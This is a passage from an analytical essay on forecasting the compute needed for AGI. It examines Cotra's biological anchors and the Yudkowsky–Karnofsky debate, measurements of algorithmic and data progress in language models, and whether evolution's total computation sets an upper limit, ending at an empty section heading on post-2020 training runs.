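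Even the hardware gap is hard to measure, because it depends on how many FLOP/s the brain performs. Another comment there gives about 1e11 FLOP/s per watt for processors in 2020. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it is 500 times more energy-efficient than those processors. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s would make it 5 to 50,000 times more efficient.

Only the processor, among Christiano's cases, is relevant to algorithms. He calculates that a brain gets about 300 times as many FLOP per watt as a V100. He guesses that about a factor of 30 is a real difference in efficiency, and that the remaining factor of ten comes from arranging the computation to make it easier to program. Kidneys and solar panels don't perform FLOP, so the gaps in those cases can support an estimate of FLOP per task only by analogy.

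Cannell has proposed a rule that would supply the missing factor. He suggests that, for sufficiently flexible and efficient architectures, the abilities of both brains and artificial networks are proportional to P = C × T, where C is the computation in each cycle and T is the number of training cycles. P is training compute, so on this view engineers should need about as much as a brain uses in growing up, which is 1e24 FLOP by Cotra's figures. But the rule relies on experts to rank brains and networks by intelligence, and limiting it to "sufficiently flexible and efficient" architectures assumes much of what is in question. DeepMind's StarCraft system used about 1e23 FLOP in training, as much as a child's brain performs in three years. The system can only play StarCraft, which a three-year-old can't do, so it is not clear which should rank higher.

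The retina allows a better direct comparison of operations because its job is narrower. If its cells work at the brain's average rate, Moravec's neuron counts imply that it performs about a thousandth of the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s, or 1e12. His program for finding edges and movement needs around a thousand times fewer operations than the retina, while the networks that predict how retinal cells fire need 10 to 100 times more. Whether engineered systems need fewer operations than the retina therefore depends on how much of its work they have to do.

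## Whether algorithmic progress acts as a multiplier on compute

Cotra and Yudkowsky disagree about how better algorithms lower the compute requirement. In Cotra's model, they reduce it by a factor that grows steadily over time. Forecasters who think this way often speak of effective compute, which is the physical compute of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of current methods relative to those of a reference year. A run of 1e25 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 would count as 1e26 FLOP in 2020 terms. Yudkowsky expects the builders of AGI to use "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way". If he is right, there may be no fixed factor for converting between compute used with one method and compute used with another. A forecaster could not then calculate the requirement for 2040 by dividing the requirement for 2020 by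 an efficiency gain.

### Yudkowsky's historical test

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky tests Cotra's estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years by applying it to the past. One of his examples is GPT-2, a 2019 language model built on the Transformer, a network design introduced in 2017. At Cotra's rate, he argues, developers should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the compute, without Transformers or any technique newer than 2017. Similarly, 2006 methods should have been enough for professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professional players in 2016, because ten years allows three or four halvings. Anything deep learning could do in 2021 should also have been possible with 2006 methods and about fifty times the compute. Yudkowsky thinks this is plainly false,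 since in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks more than a few layers deep.

The test may use the wrong rate, since Cotra did not mean her halving times to describe narrow tasks such as Go. One commenter guessed that she would call her rate an average and expect much faster progress on some tasks. If the compute needed halves every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, the multiples become about 3 for GPT-2 and 180 for Go.

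Cotra herself replied that her definition of a year's compute requirement allows a team several years of work, so a team starting in 2006 could use methods it invented along the way. On that definition, she thought good researchers could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she was not sure of the ratios. This makes her position more plausible but much harder to check, because nobody can find out what a very well-funded team would have invented in 2006.

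### Methods that stop improving

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, supported Yudkowsky's point in the comments with older examples. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, a search technique chess programs had used for decades, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute. She also asked whether chatbots like ELIZA, a 1960s program that followed hand-written rules, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Such programs can hardly use more compute.

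Mark Xu answered that every algorithm improves with more compute over some range, above which returns diminish steeply. New algorithms perform about as well as old ones at small scales, and their main advantage is that they keep improving over a longer range. The relation between compute and performance could then look smooth for decades because researchers keep replacing algorithms that have reached their limits, even though no single algorithm would sustain the trend.

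Kosoy asked why the relation should stay smooth across such different algorithms. She also pointed out that once 2020 algorithms reach their limit, they would need an astronomical amount of compute to match a later algorithm, so it is unclear what an amount of "2020 compute" means. This objection affects Cotra's starting point as well as her rate of progress. Cotra's distribution describes how much compute would be enough with 2020 methods, which is useful only if those methods keep improving as compute increases to that amount.

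Paul Christiano commissioned a comparison of the chess program Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a much later program. Stockfish 8 could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the compute Fritz used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of Fritz's computing by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware seems to have mattered more. But software matters more if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old software basically cannot reach it with more compute. Better software was therefore worth about a fiftyfold increase in compute at the 1995 level of play, and an increase too large to measure at the 2015 level.

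### Epoch AI's study of language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study for Epoch AI, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the rate of progress from the published scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. The score is the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next. They fitted a formula in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters and more data, and in which each passing year has the same effect as having more of both. By this formula, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), three to five times as fast as Cotra assumed.

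The study is weaker evidence that progress acts as a multiplier, because the formula assumes that it does. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, including three that allowed different kinds of change in how quickly loss falls as models grow. These three fitted the data almost as well as the version they chose, so it is hard to tell from the data which kind of progress occurred.

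Extending Ho and colleagues' rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a total compute saving of about 22,000-fold, but they did not observe a saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They thought that some recent innovations might give little or no benefit in small models, and that some older designs were more efficient than the Transformer at small scales. Their results did not show that modern methods could make a tiny model perform like a huge one.

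### A gain with no single size

Suppose an old and a new training method each need 1e6 FLOP to bring a model's error rate down to 8%. Each further halving of the error multiplies the compute needed by 100 with the old method and by 10 with the new one.

| Error rate | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1e6 | 1e6 | None |
| 4% | 1e8 | 1e7 | 10-fold |
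| 2% | 1e10 | 1e8 | 100-fold |
| 1% | 1e12 | 1e9 | 1,000-fold |

The new method is the same in every row, but the saving depends on the error rate developers want. Suppose they all adopt it at once and spend ten times as much each year. Someone who compares each year's best model with the old method will record a tenfold gain in efficiency every year, even though nobody has discovered anything since the first year.

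Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this pattern in language models. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the leading design before 2017, which read a text in order and carry a memory forward from word to word. They trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million on the same text, and tuned both. They then fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached at each level of compute, after subtracting 1.9 for the part of the loss that they estimated no model could remove:

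**Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093**

**LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067**

A tenfold increase in training compute reduces the removable loss by about 19% for a Transformer and 14% for an LSTM. This difference compounds, so the Transformer's compute advantage roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reduce the removable loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. They estimated a ratio of about 77 at the compute levels typical of 2017.

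This is the closest thing to a direct experiment on the GPT-2 half of Yudkowsky's test, and it supports him on the size of the Transformer's advantage. Ho and colleagues had estimated that advantage at only about sevenfold, with a range of 3 to 46, but even the bottom of that range is more than the factor of two that he derived from Cotra's rate. The experiment gives less support to the idea that old methods cannot do the job at all. On the fitted curves, an LSTM can still match a Transformer if it has enough compute, although it needs a growing multiple of the Transformer's compute to do so.

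Other improvements since 2017 were worth much less. Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and undid one change at a time. By this measure, normalizing signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it had improved efficiency 1.87-fold, a better way of encoding word order 1.44-fold, and a new activation function 1.17-fold. Multiplying the separate gains from all the post-2017 changes they tested gives 3.55, but undoing all the changes together reduced efficiency only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T. Even improvements that don't depend on scale may therefore not multiply together.

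Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total algorithmic gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels. This is roughly the product of a factor of 352 from the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7 from using more data per parameter, as DeepMind recommended in 2022, and 2.6 from all the gains they treat as independent of scale. At 1e16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. Moore's law would have made hardware about 32 times more efficient over ten years, so for someone training small models, algorithms may have improved less than chips.

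These totals are very uncertain, because they come from extending the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, up or down, while keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Few people have studied how best to scale up an LSTM, and better settings might narrow its gap with the Transformer. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows is more secure than any estimate of how large that advantage is in large models.

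It also makes the rate of progress depend on which baseline the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern models, all built the same way but each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise relative to ordinary Transformers.

### How much comes from better data

Better training data may account for more of the gains than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, collected a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 1e19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in text reduced the compute needed by a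 factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for six years of improvements in recipes.

Those two savings multiply to about 44-fold. But when Patel and Han compared the 2025 recipe and text directly with those of 2019, they found that efficiency had grown 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. At that rate, the compute requirement halves about every 18 months, which is close to the rate for image recognition and less than half as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated.

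Patel and Han give several reasons why their figure is lower, including that some improvements may only help larger models. They think work on model design still mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable by keeping training stable and preventing computers from running out of memory as models grew. This is close to Xu's idea that new algorithms mainly extend the range in which compute helps.

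Better data may help less at large scale. A small model has limited capacity, so its developers have to choose its training text carefully, while a large one can still learn from lower-quality text. Also, most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl, and the gains from selecting within a fixed stock of text are limited.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI now allows that most of what it had called algorithmic progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain might come from a few changes that matter more at larger scale. Relaxing some of the assumptions behind the estimates could change some of them by nearly a factor of ten.

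### What this does to the compute requirement

Cotra's calculation is still coherent, because her requirement is the compute needed to reach one fixed target, where even a scale-dependent gain has a definite size, as in each row of the table above. But nobody can measure the gain at her target. Researchers have measured it at the level of AlexNet or of small language models, and she has to apply their results to a model that might need 3e34 FLOP.

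The resulting error could be in either direction. Part of the fast progress that Ho and colleagues measured may have come from running the Transformer at ever larger scales. That part would not lower the compute required for a fixed target after 2020, because Cotra's estimate for 2020 already assumed Transformers and so included their full benefit. Only new discoveries could lower it further, and these may be rarer than the measured rate implies.

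But a new discovery could also reduce compute requirements by a far larger factor at the target scale than in any experiment. If the fitted curves held at that scale, a Transformer could match an LSTM trained with 3e34 FLOP using about a millionth of the compute. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but it shows how much a modest change in an exponent could matter. By comparison, Cotra caps the total reduction by 2100 at a factor of a thousand under her medium-horizon hypothesis.

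Scale-dependent gains also connect the compute people can afford with what they know, which Yudkowsky treated separately. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), such gains become easier to find as compute grows, because an improvement that is hard to tell from noise in a small experiment becomes obvious in a large one. For example, if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

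Carl Shulman had made a related argument in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue. He argued that forecasters should pay most attention to compute, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human effort going into AI had grown by only a few, and because better hardware had caused some of the progress in software. Kosoy objected that steady effort still produces a growing stock of algorithms, so forecasters cannot treat algorithms as fixed. But if discoveries tend to follow compute, a graph of compute gives some information about knowledge, which Yudkowsky thought nobody could graph, though it does not show how much each discovery lowers the compute requirement.

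### Three changes of method

Yudkowsky suggested mixture-of-experts, without much confidence, as an example of a method that needs less compute. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a component that sends each word to only a few of them. This lets the model have a huge number of parameters without using them all at every step. Developers usually train the experts together by gradient descent, so the method departs less from ordinary training than the separately trained pieces he imagined.

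Studies have found that the technique saves training compute, but they disagree about how much. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and put the saving at no more than about twofold. Forethought cites two other studies, one of which found a sevenfold saving at 1e22 FLOP and the other a twentyfold saving at 1e20 FLOP. In both of those studies, the saving grows with compute.

Mixture-of-experts therefore fits the multiplier view if the multiplier can change with scale, but it fits Cotra's formula less well. Most parameters in a mixture-of-experts model are idle at any moment, so on average each may account for much less than the 1 to 100 FLOP per run that she assumed. A model that runs at her 1e16 FLOP per subjective second could then have many more parameters than she expected. Under her formula, the extra parameters would require more training data and so raise the compute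 estimate, although developers use the technique to save compute.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is harder to describe as a multiplier. Developers have a trained language model write out long chains of reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check, then reinforce the chains that lead to correct answers. Forethought thinks this probably caused the largest single leap in AI performance in recent years. But the method only works if the model already succeeds some of the time, because otherwise there are no correct chains to reinforce. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes its success partly to better data, which had made the starting models good enough to solve some of the problems.

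The same training procedure could help a strong model a great deal and a weak one hardly at all. Forethought expects the benefit to depend on scale but finds no conclusive evidence that it does. The effect of reinforcement learning is hard to isolate because it comes after several other stages of training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how well the resulting skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

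Gundlach and colleagues mention an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in initial training compute. Such a figure can only be an average over tasks that both kinds of model can do. If older models stop improving with more compute before they can do a task, as with the chess programs of 1995, no finite multiplier describes the gain.

The factor of ten also leaves out the compute used to run the model. Reasoning models do better partly because they use more compute each time they answer, but Cotra's requirement counts only training. A developer might be able to choose between a model trained with more compute that answers at once and one trained with less that thinks for an hour. The training compute required for a task would then vary with how much compute the developer is willing to use to run the model.

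Cotra's model can represent longer thinking as more subjective time at the same FLOP per subjective second. At three or four words per subjective second, a language model that writes 10,000 words of reasoning before it answers has spent about fifty subjective minutes on the problem, much like a person who thinks for longer with the same brain. But her formula has no term for how much training an extra hour of thought can replace.

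Yudkowsky had pointed out that the division between training and running is a product of current methods. A chess program in 1988 got its strength from searching through moves as it played, with little or no training beforehand, and in 1999 he expected an AGI to learn while it was thinking. The use of compute at run time therefore supports his claim that new methods can change where compute is used as well as reduce how much is needed. The best measurements of a multiplier exclude the changes that are hardest to express as a multiplier. Ho and colleagues measured only the initial training of language models, and Gundlach and colleagues left out reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

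### Karnofsky's doubts about a new paradigm

Yudkowsky thought that if people had until 2040, they would find a better way to build minds than training enormous networks with gradient descent. He guaranteed that superintelligences would not build them that way. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky doubted that a new paradigm would be dominant by then, even if somebody had built AGI. He pointed to deep learning's recent record and to the long history of neural networks, which had gone in and out of fashion but had been among the leading approaches for most of the time that people had worked on AI. The field may have changed direction more often before 2012, but he thought this was probably because it was making less progress.

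Karnofsky also read Yudkowsky as expecting AGI to use software well over a hundred times as efficient as the brain's. Karnofsky would not bet on that for an AGI built in the coming decades, whatever might be possible in principle.

Karnofsky has so far been right about the paradigm, since mixture-of-experts models and reasoning models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. His argument is weaker as a defence of Cotra's numbers, because Yudkowsky did not think it would take a new paradigm to make them wrong. Yudkowsky counted improved mixture-of-experts as part of deep learning and wrote that even a change that small would be enough if it cut the compute required by more than half every two years. At one halving every two years, a sevenfold saving is equivalent to more than five years of progress.

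A commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought this was the best objection to the report. The commenter thought Cotra gave too much weight to scaling up existing models and should have modelled improvements in how well models scale. The Transformer was one such improvement, and it came from within deep learning three years before she wrote.

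## Whether evolution's total computation sets an upper limit

Evolution's total computation seems to set an upper limit on the compute that AGI requires. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of minds, so people who could perform as much computation, and use it at least as well, should be able to produce intelligence too. This argument would hold even if AGI worked nothing like a brain, and new methods would not invalidate the limit, because they can only lower the compute requirement. But the argument needs an estimate of how much computation evolution performed, and a reason to think that people could use that much at least as well.

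### How Cotra reached 1e41

Cotra calculates her total by multiplying a length of time by a rate. Almost all animals have neurons, so she dates the first neurons to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounds to 1e16.

For the rate, she relies on a blog post that estimates how many wild animals are alive. Nematodes, a group of small worms, number between 1e20 and 1e22. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra assumes that each worm performs 1e4 FLOP/s, a little more than one operation per synapse per second. The calculation is then:

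**1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP**

Seven billion human brains at 1e15 FLOP/s perform 7e24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes' 1e25. But the human population was tiny for most of its history, so Cotra treats the average animal as a nematode.

An error in any of the three factors changes the total by the same proportion. The length of time is the least uncertain, since even a billion years would only triple the total. The worm population could be off by a factor of ten either way. The computation in each worm is more uncertain. Carlsmith's plausible range for the human brain extends a factor of a hundred above and below 1e15 FLOP/s. If the same uncertainty applies to worms, the extremes of all three factors give totals from 1e38 to about 3e44.

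*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives an older estimate based on insects. It assumes 1e19 insects, each with the 1e5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplies by ten to allow for other animals, which makes 1e25 neurons. Simulating them would take Cotra's 1e25 FLOP/s only if each neuron needed one operation a second. Very simple neuron models use about 1,000, and a model with realistic electrical behaviour uses 1.2 million. At 1,000 operations a second per neuron, a billion years of evolution comes to about 3e44 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom's full range, for a computer that reruns evolution in one year, is 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s, or 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP in total, although their inputs imply a low end nearer 3e41. Cotra's figure is therefore towards the low end of the estimates a neuron count can support.

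### Why Cotra thought this much would probably be enough

Cotra estimated about a 90% chance that the evolution hypothesis, or one that needs less compute, would work with 2020 methods if developers had the right data and training environments. She thought somebody could defend 75%, but did not see how anyone could defend 50% or less.

The evolution hypothesis is a distribution centred on 1e41 FLOP, so half of its 10% weight lies above that figure. Cotra therefore assigns a probability of at most 85% to 1e41 FLOP being enough.

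Her first reason is that AI systems had already learned to recognise objects, control movement and play complex games with far less computation than evolution used to produce comparable abilities. At 1e25 FLOP/s, evolution performed as much computation in a hundredth of a second as AlphaStar's entire training run used. If developers used compute no more efficiently than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish. This is good evidence that gradient descent uses compute more efficiently than natural selection on some tasks. But researchers publish results on the tasks that networks manage to learn, and general intelligence was not one of them.

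Cotra also saw obvious ways to save compute. The number of animals alive depends on how many a habitat can feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would need. Survival is a noisy test of ability, and developers could design less noisy ones.

Cotra's last reason is the amount of computation, which is nearly twenty orders of magnitude more than anyone could afford in 2020. It would be enough to train a network over 100 million times larger than existing ones, on much more data than past trends suggest it would need. Few experts have ever thought about such a training run, so Cotra saw little reason to trust a confident judgement that it would fail. This is a fair argument against being sure of failure, but it does not justify a 90% probability of success.

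The argument doesn't require anyone to simulate evolution. Cotra suggests that developers might spend the compute on one enormous network, on a smaller network with far more data, or on a network that grows during training. The claim that 1e41 FLOP is enough can therefore rest on evolution's success or on a judgement about what neural networks could do with that much compute. Most critics have attacked the argument from evolution's success, which is the one that bases the limit on biology.

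### The cost of a world

Cotra's total covers only the computation done by animals' neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that a rerun of evolution would also have to compute the environment those neurons respond to, just as a Go program has to keep track of the board. He had found the evolution estimate persuasive because he agreed that anyone who literally reran evolution would have a good chance of producing human-level intelligence. He did not know how detailed the environment would have to be, and his examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs a computer capable of about 5e11 FLOP/s, to a planet with a complex atmosphere.

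*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) calculates how much computation these examples would add. Running the Minecraft computer throughout evolutionary history takes 5e27 FLOP, and running a machine used for global atmospheric simulations takes 4e29 FLOP. Both are negligible next to 1e41 FLOP.

But each of those figures is for a single computer, and evolution's total covers 1e21 animals at a time. Simulating the world would take as much computation as simulating the neurons if about fifty million worms shared each Minecraft-sized computer. If every worm needed its own, the world would take about 5e48 FLOP. Cotra expects environments to need much less computation than the models trained in them. That is reasonable for a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP/s, but it is a much less safe assumption for a worm that runs at 1e4 FLOP/s, and worms account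 for nearly all of her total.

The forecaster Misha Yagudin, whose comments Sempere reports, suggested judging the problem by how much computation the environment requires compared with the neurons. An extra 10% would be within the model's precision, but an equal amount would be a concern. Ten times as much would make the estimate a mistake, and 1e10 times as much would make it a disaster.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the artificial world would have to be realistic. Evolution took place in a physically detailed world that nobody had to compute, but a simple artificial one that rewards abstract reasoning might produce intelligence more efficiently. This is plausible, but nobody has seen evolution produce intelligence in a simple world. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the least detailed world that would suffice. They stopped partly because the answer would depend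 on someone's judgment of how little computation evolution could have needed, rather than on how much it used.

One way to avoid the question is to count everything that happened, both inside and outside animals. The blogger Meandering Moose allows one FLOP per second for every atom in ten billion people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and gets 1e60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per second per atom is much too low and the factor of a million is arbitrary.

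Ege Erdil instead starts from Earth's energy budget of about 4e24 joules a year, and uses Landauer's principle to convert this into a maximum number of bits erased. After large deductions for the inefficiency of physical systems and for energy that evolution did not use, Erdil gets 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's minimum with the energy that brains or whole human bodies use per operation, and get 6e40 and 2e40 FLOP, respectively.

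| What the estimate counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Earth's energy, converted at the human body's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2e40 |
| Nematode-like nervous systems (Cotra) | 1e41 |
| 1e25 neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s each (from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs) | 3e44 |
| Earth's energy, starting from Landauer's minimum (Erdil) | 1e45 |
| Atoms in living things and their environment (Meandering Moose) | 1e60 |

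Ahuja and Schmidt present the lowest figure, near 1e41 FLOP, as a better upper limit than Cotra's, but it is hard to reconcile with the others. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs 5e13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, Earth's energy over a billion years would yield 2e47 FLOP, or about 2e44 to 2e45 after Erdil's deduction for unused energy. The lowest figure therefore implies that evolution used less than a millionth of the energy. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself, so an energy budget does not cap what a simulation would require.

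### How lucky evolution was

Even a perfect count would describe a single attempt that succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom ask how many attempts fail. They contrast a world in which most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one in which only 1 in 10^1000 does. People in either world would look back and find that evolution had produced their ancestors, because on planets where it failed there is nobody to look. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. It matters because the compute that somebody should expect to need depends on the odds:

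**Expected compute = compute per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds**

If evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a million, the upper limit rises from 1e41 to 1e47 FLOP. If it does so on only one in 10^1000, evolution's total computation sets no practical limit.

Philosophers disagree about how strongly our existence supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. This favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of what biologists discover, which some philosophers find objectionable. Under the rival Self-Sampling Assumption, we reason as if we were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist, and we have to look for clues in the history of life.

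Some of those clues hold up despite the selection effect. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all intelligent, and their last common ancestor resembled a flatworm. Humans could have evolved without intelligent octopuses, so our existence doesn't explain why octopuses are intelligent. In a set of slides, Shulman concludes that this level of intelligence is relatively easy to evolve from such an ancestor, but identifies two ways luck could still have mattered. The step from a chimpanzee's or a crow's intelligence to a human's may be very hard. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, and we see its descendants everywhere because we descend from it too.

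Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution moderately or not at all, depending on which philosophical assumptions are right. Under some of these assumptions, the hypothesis that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve remains consistent with the evidence, although the evidence rules out many specific versions of it.

Erdil, whose notes Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, puts the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude. He uses the economist Robin Hanson's model of how civilisations arise, in which evolution must pass about six very unlikely steps and one planet in 1e20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space. On this model, a simulation would need far less than 1e20 times the compute, because one long run is much more useful than many short ones. If each step usually takes far longer than the time available, the chance of completing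 all six rises roughly as the sixth power of the time. Running a single world about 2,000 times longer would then help as much as running 1e20 worlds side by side. With only three hard steps, it would have to run about five million times longer.

Erdil also gives a reason to make no correction. In Hanson's model, the hard steps are spread fairly evenly over time, so the last should have come about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved in the past 10 million years, none of them was a hard step. Some hard steps may even have come before the first neurons, and a programmer who starts with simple nerve nets would not have to repeat those.

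### Waste, and what it takes to avoid it

Natural selection did not act only on intelligence, which suggests that producing intelligence could take much less computation than evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom list several inefficiencies. Much of selection acted on other traits, such as immune defences against evolving parasites. Selection also often favoured less intelligence, because bigger brains use more energy and mature more slowly, and learning is less useful to animals that die young. Mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring, and evolution can get stuck on designs that a person would see how to improve. Programmers could avoid much of this, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether doing so would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

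Cotra agreed that developers could probably improve on evolution, but she kept her median at 1e41, partly because she had left out the forerunners of neurons and the DNA of early animals. Simulating that DNA might take more computation than simulating the animals' few neurons. She called leaving the median alone an "easy fudge" to make up for these omissions. Lowering it would also have put the evolution hypothesis below the long-horizon one, although the evolution hypothesis is supposed to describe less efficient training.

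We cannot assume that the possible savings offset the computation missing from the estimate, because researchers can get those savings only if they know how to run the search. Jennifer Lin, another critic whose work Ahuja and Schmidt review, points out that evolution searched through a space of possible brains that researchers do not know how to specify. A brain's wiring is more complicated than that of a 2020 neural network, and it changes during an animal's life. Without a description of the designs to try, a programmer could not begin to rerun evolution, even with 1e41 FLOP. The programmer could instead choose a network design and train it by gradient descent, but then evolution's success would no longer be evidence that the procedure will work.

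Both ways of deriving an upper limit from evolution have problems. Simulating the early Earth with all the relevant physics would probably produce intelligence, with luck, but it would take vastly more than 1e41 FLOP, and nobody knows the starting conditions. Simulating animals with neural networks for brains might take no more than 1e41 FLOP, but nobody knows whether the animals would ever become intelligent.

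### The dilemma in Yudkowsky's dialogue

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody could have reached AGI with support vector machines, an earlier method of machine learning, because beyond a certain point more compute did not improve their answers. He thinks critics should have told Moravec in 1988 that, even if his biology was right, he did not know what future researchers would achieve with a given amount of compute.

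The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy then asks how a calculation that yields an upper limit could be uninformative. Yudkowsky replies that the calculation yields an upper limit only if the proposed network would work. He doubted that it would because of a prediction about GPT that later models have not borne out.

Yudkowsky has said that Cotra's estimate is predictably too high, but he now denies that it is even a soft upper limit, which his opponent sees as a contradiction. If the estimate is too high, the true requirement is below it, so the estimate is an upper limit. If something like Cotra's method would work with about as much computation as she estimates, her figure is both an upper limit and probably too high. If ignorance adds to the computation required, her figure is neither.

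Yudkowsky points out that this has happened before, since Cotra's proposal would use ten trillion times the computation of the single brain that earlier forecasters relied on. But that supports only the possibility that her figure is also too low. He then concedes that the objection is partly fair, and distinguishes his doubts about biology from his view that Cotra's dates are too late.

He could have kept both of his original claims by applying them to different years. Cotra's network might have failed in 2020 no matter how much was spent on it, in which case her figure was not an upper limit then. Researchers might still find a method by 2045 that needs less compute than she estimated. The two claims are then consistent, but the second is a forecast about research and needs its own evidence.

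Yudkowsky comes much closer to accepting evolution's total computation as an upper limit. He had dismissed 1e43 as predictably too high, which by his opponent's logic makes it an upper limit, and in his imagined evolutionary tournament of 1960 he assumes that this much compute would work. Adam Shimi, defending him in the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, thought Yudkowsky would accept a full simulation of evolution as a limit if the necessary detail could be worked out. But Shimi considered the number so vast, and the necessary detail so uncertain, that the limit was irrelevant to forecasts.

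Karnofsky had trouble seeing how the 1e43 estimate could be irrelevant. He agreed that it was a poor median, and suspected that the person who calculated it in 2006 had meant it as something more like a soft upper limit. He took it seriously because people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that people use each operation at least as well as evolution did. If they do, the limit holds, apart from the correction for luck. AI's record on vision and games supports the premise, but it is not certain, because an evolutionary search is difficult to specify. Karnofsky's position is a reasonable judgement about researchers, but it makes 1e41 a soft limit that depends on their skill. Evolution's success does not show that the same amount of compute would be enough for them.

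### What the limit does to an estimate

A soft limit near 1e41 FLOP is a reason to give little probability to higher requirements, and this can indirectly affect a central estimate. For example, if a forecaster rules out requirements below 1e23 FLOP, as Cotra did, and spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude from there to the limit, the median depends on where the limit is.

| Upper limit (FLOP) | Resulting median (FLOP) |
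|---|---|
| 1e41 | 1e32 |
| 1e47, after the largest correction for luck | 1e35 |
| 1e60, for a simulation of atoms | 3e41 |

If a forecaster spreads probability evenly across the orders of magnitude below the limit, raising the limit by one order of magnitude raises the median by half an order. Yudkowsky would object to the even spread because it treats ignorance as evidence about where the middle lies. A forecaster with separate evidence that the requirement is around 1e30 would hardly need to change their estimate if the limit moved from 1e41 to 1e47. The limit matters most to people who think AGI may need enormous amounts of compute. Using it to estimate when AGI will arrive also requires forecasts of how much compute developers will be able to afford and how fast their methods will improve.

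## How AI systems trained since 2020 compare with the estimates

When Cotra wrote, the largest training runs used a few times 1e23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP. It also finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four- to sixfold). Some companies may have finished larger runs without announcing them.

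### The largest known run on Cotra's scale

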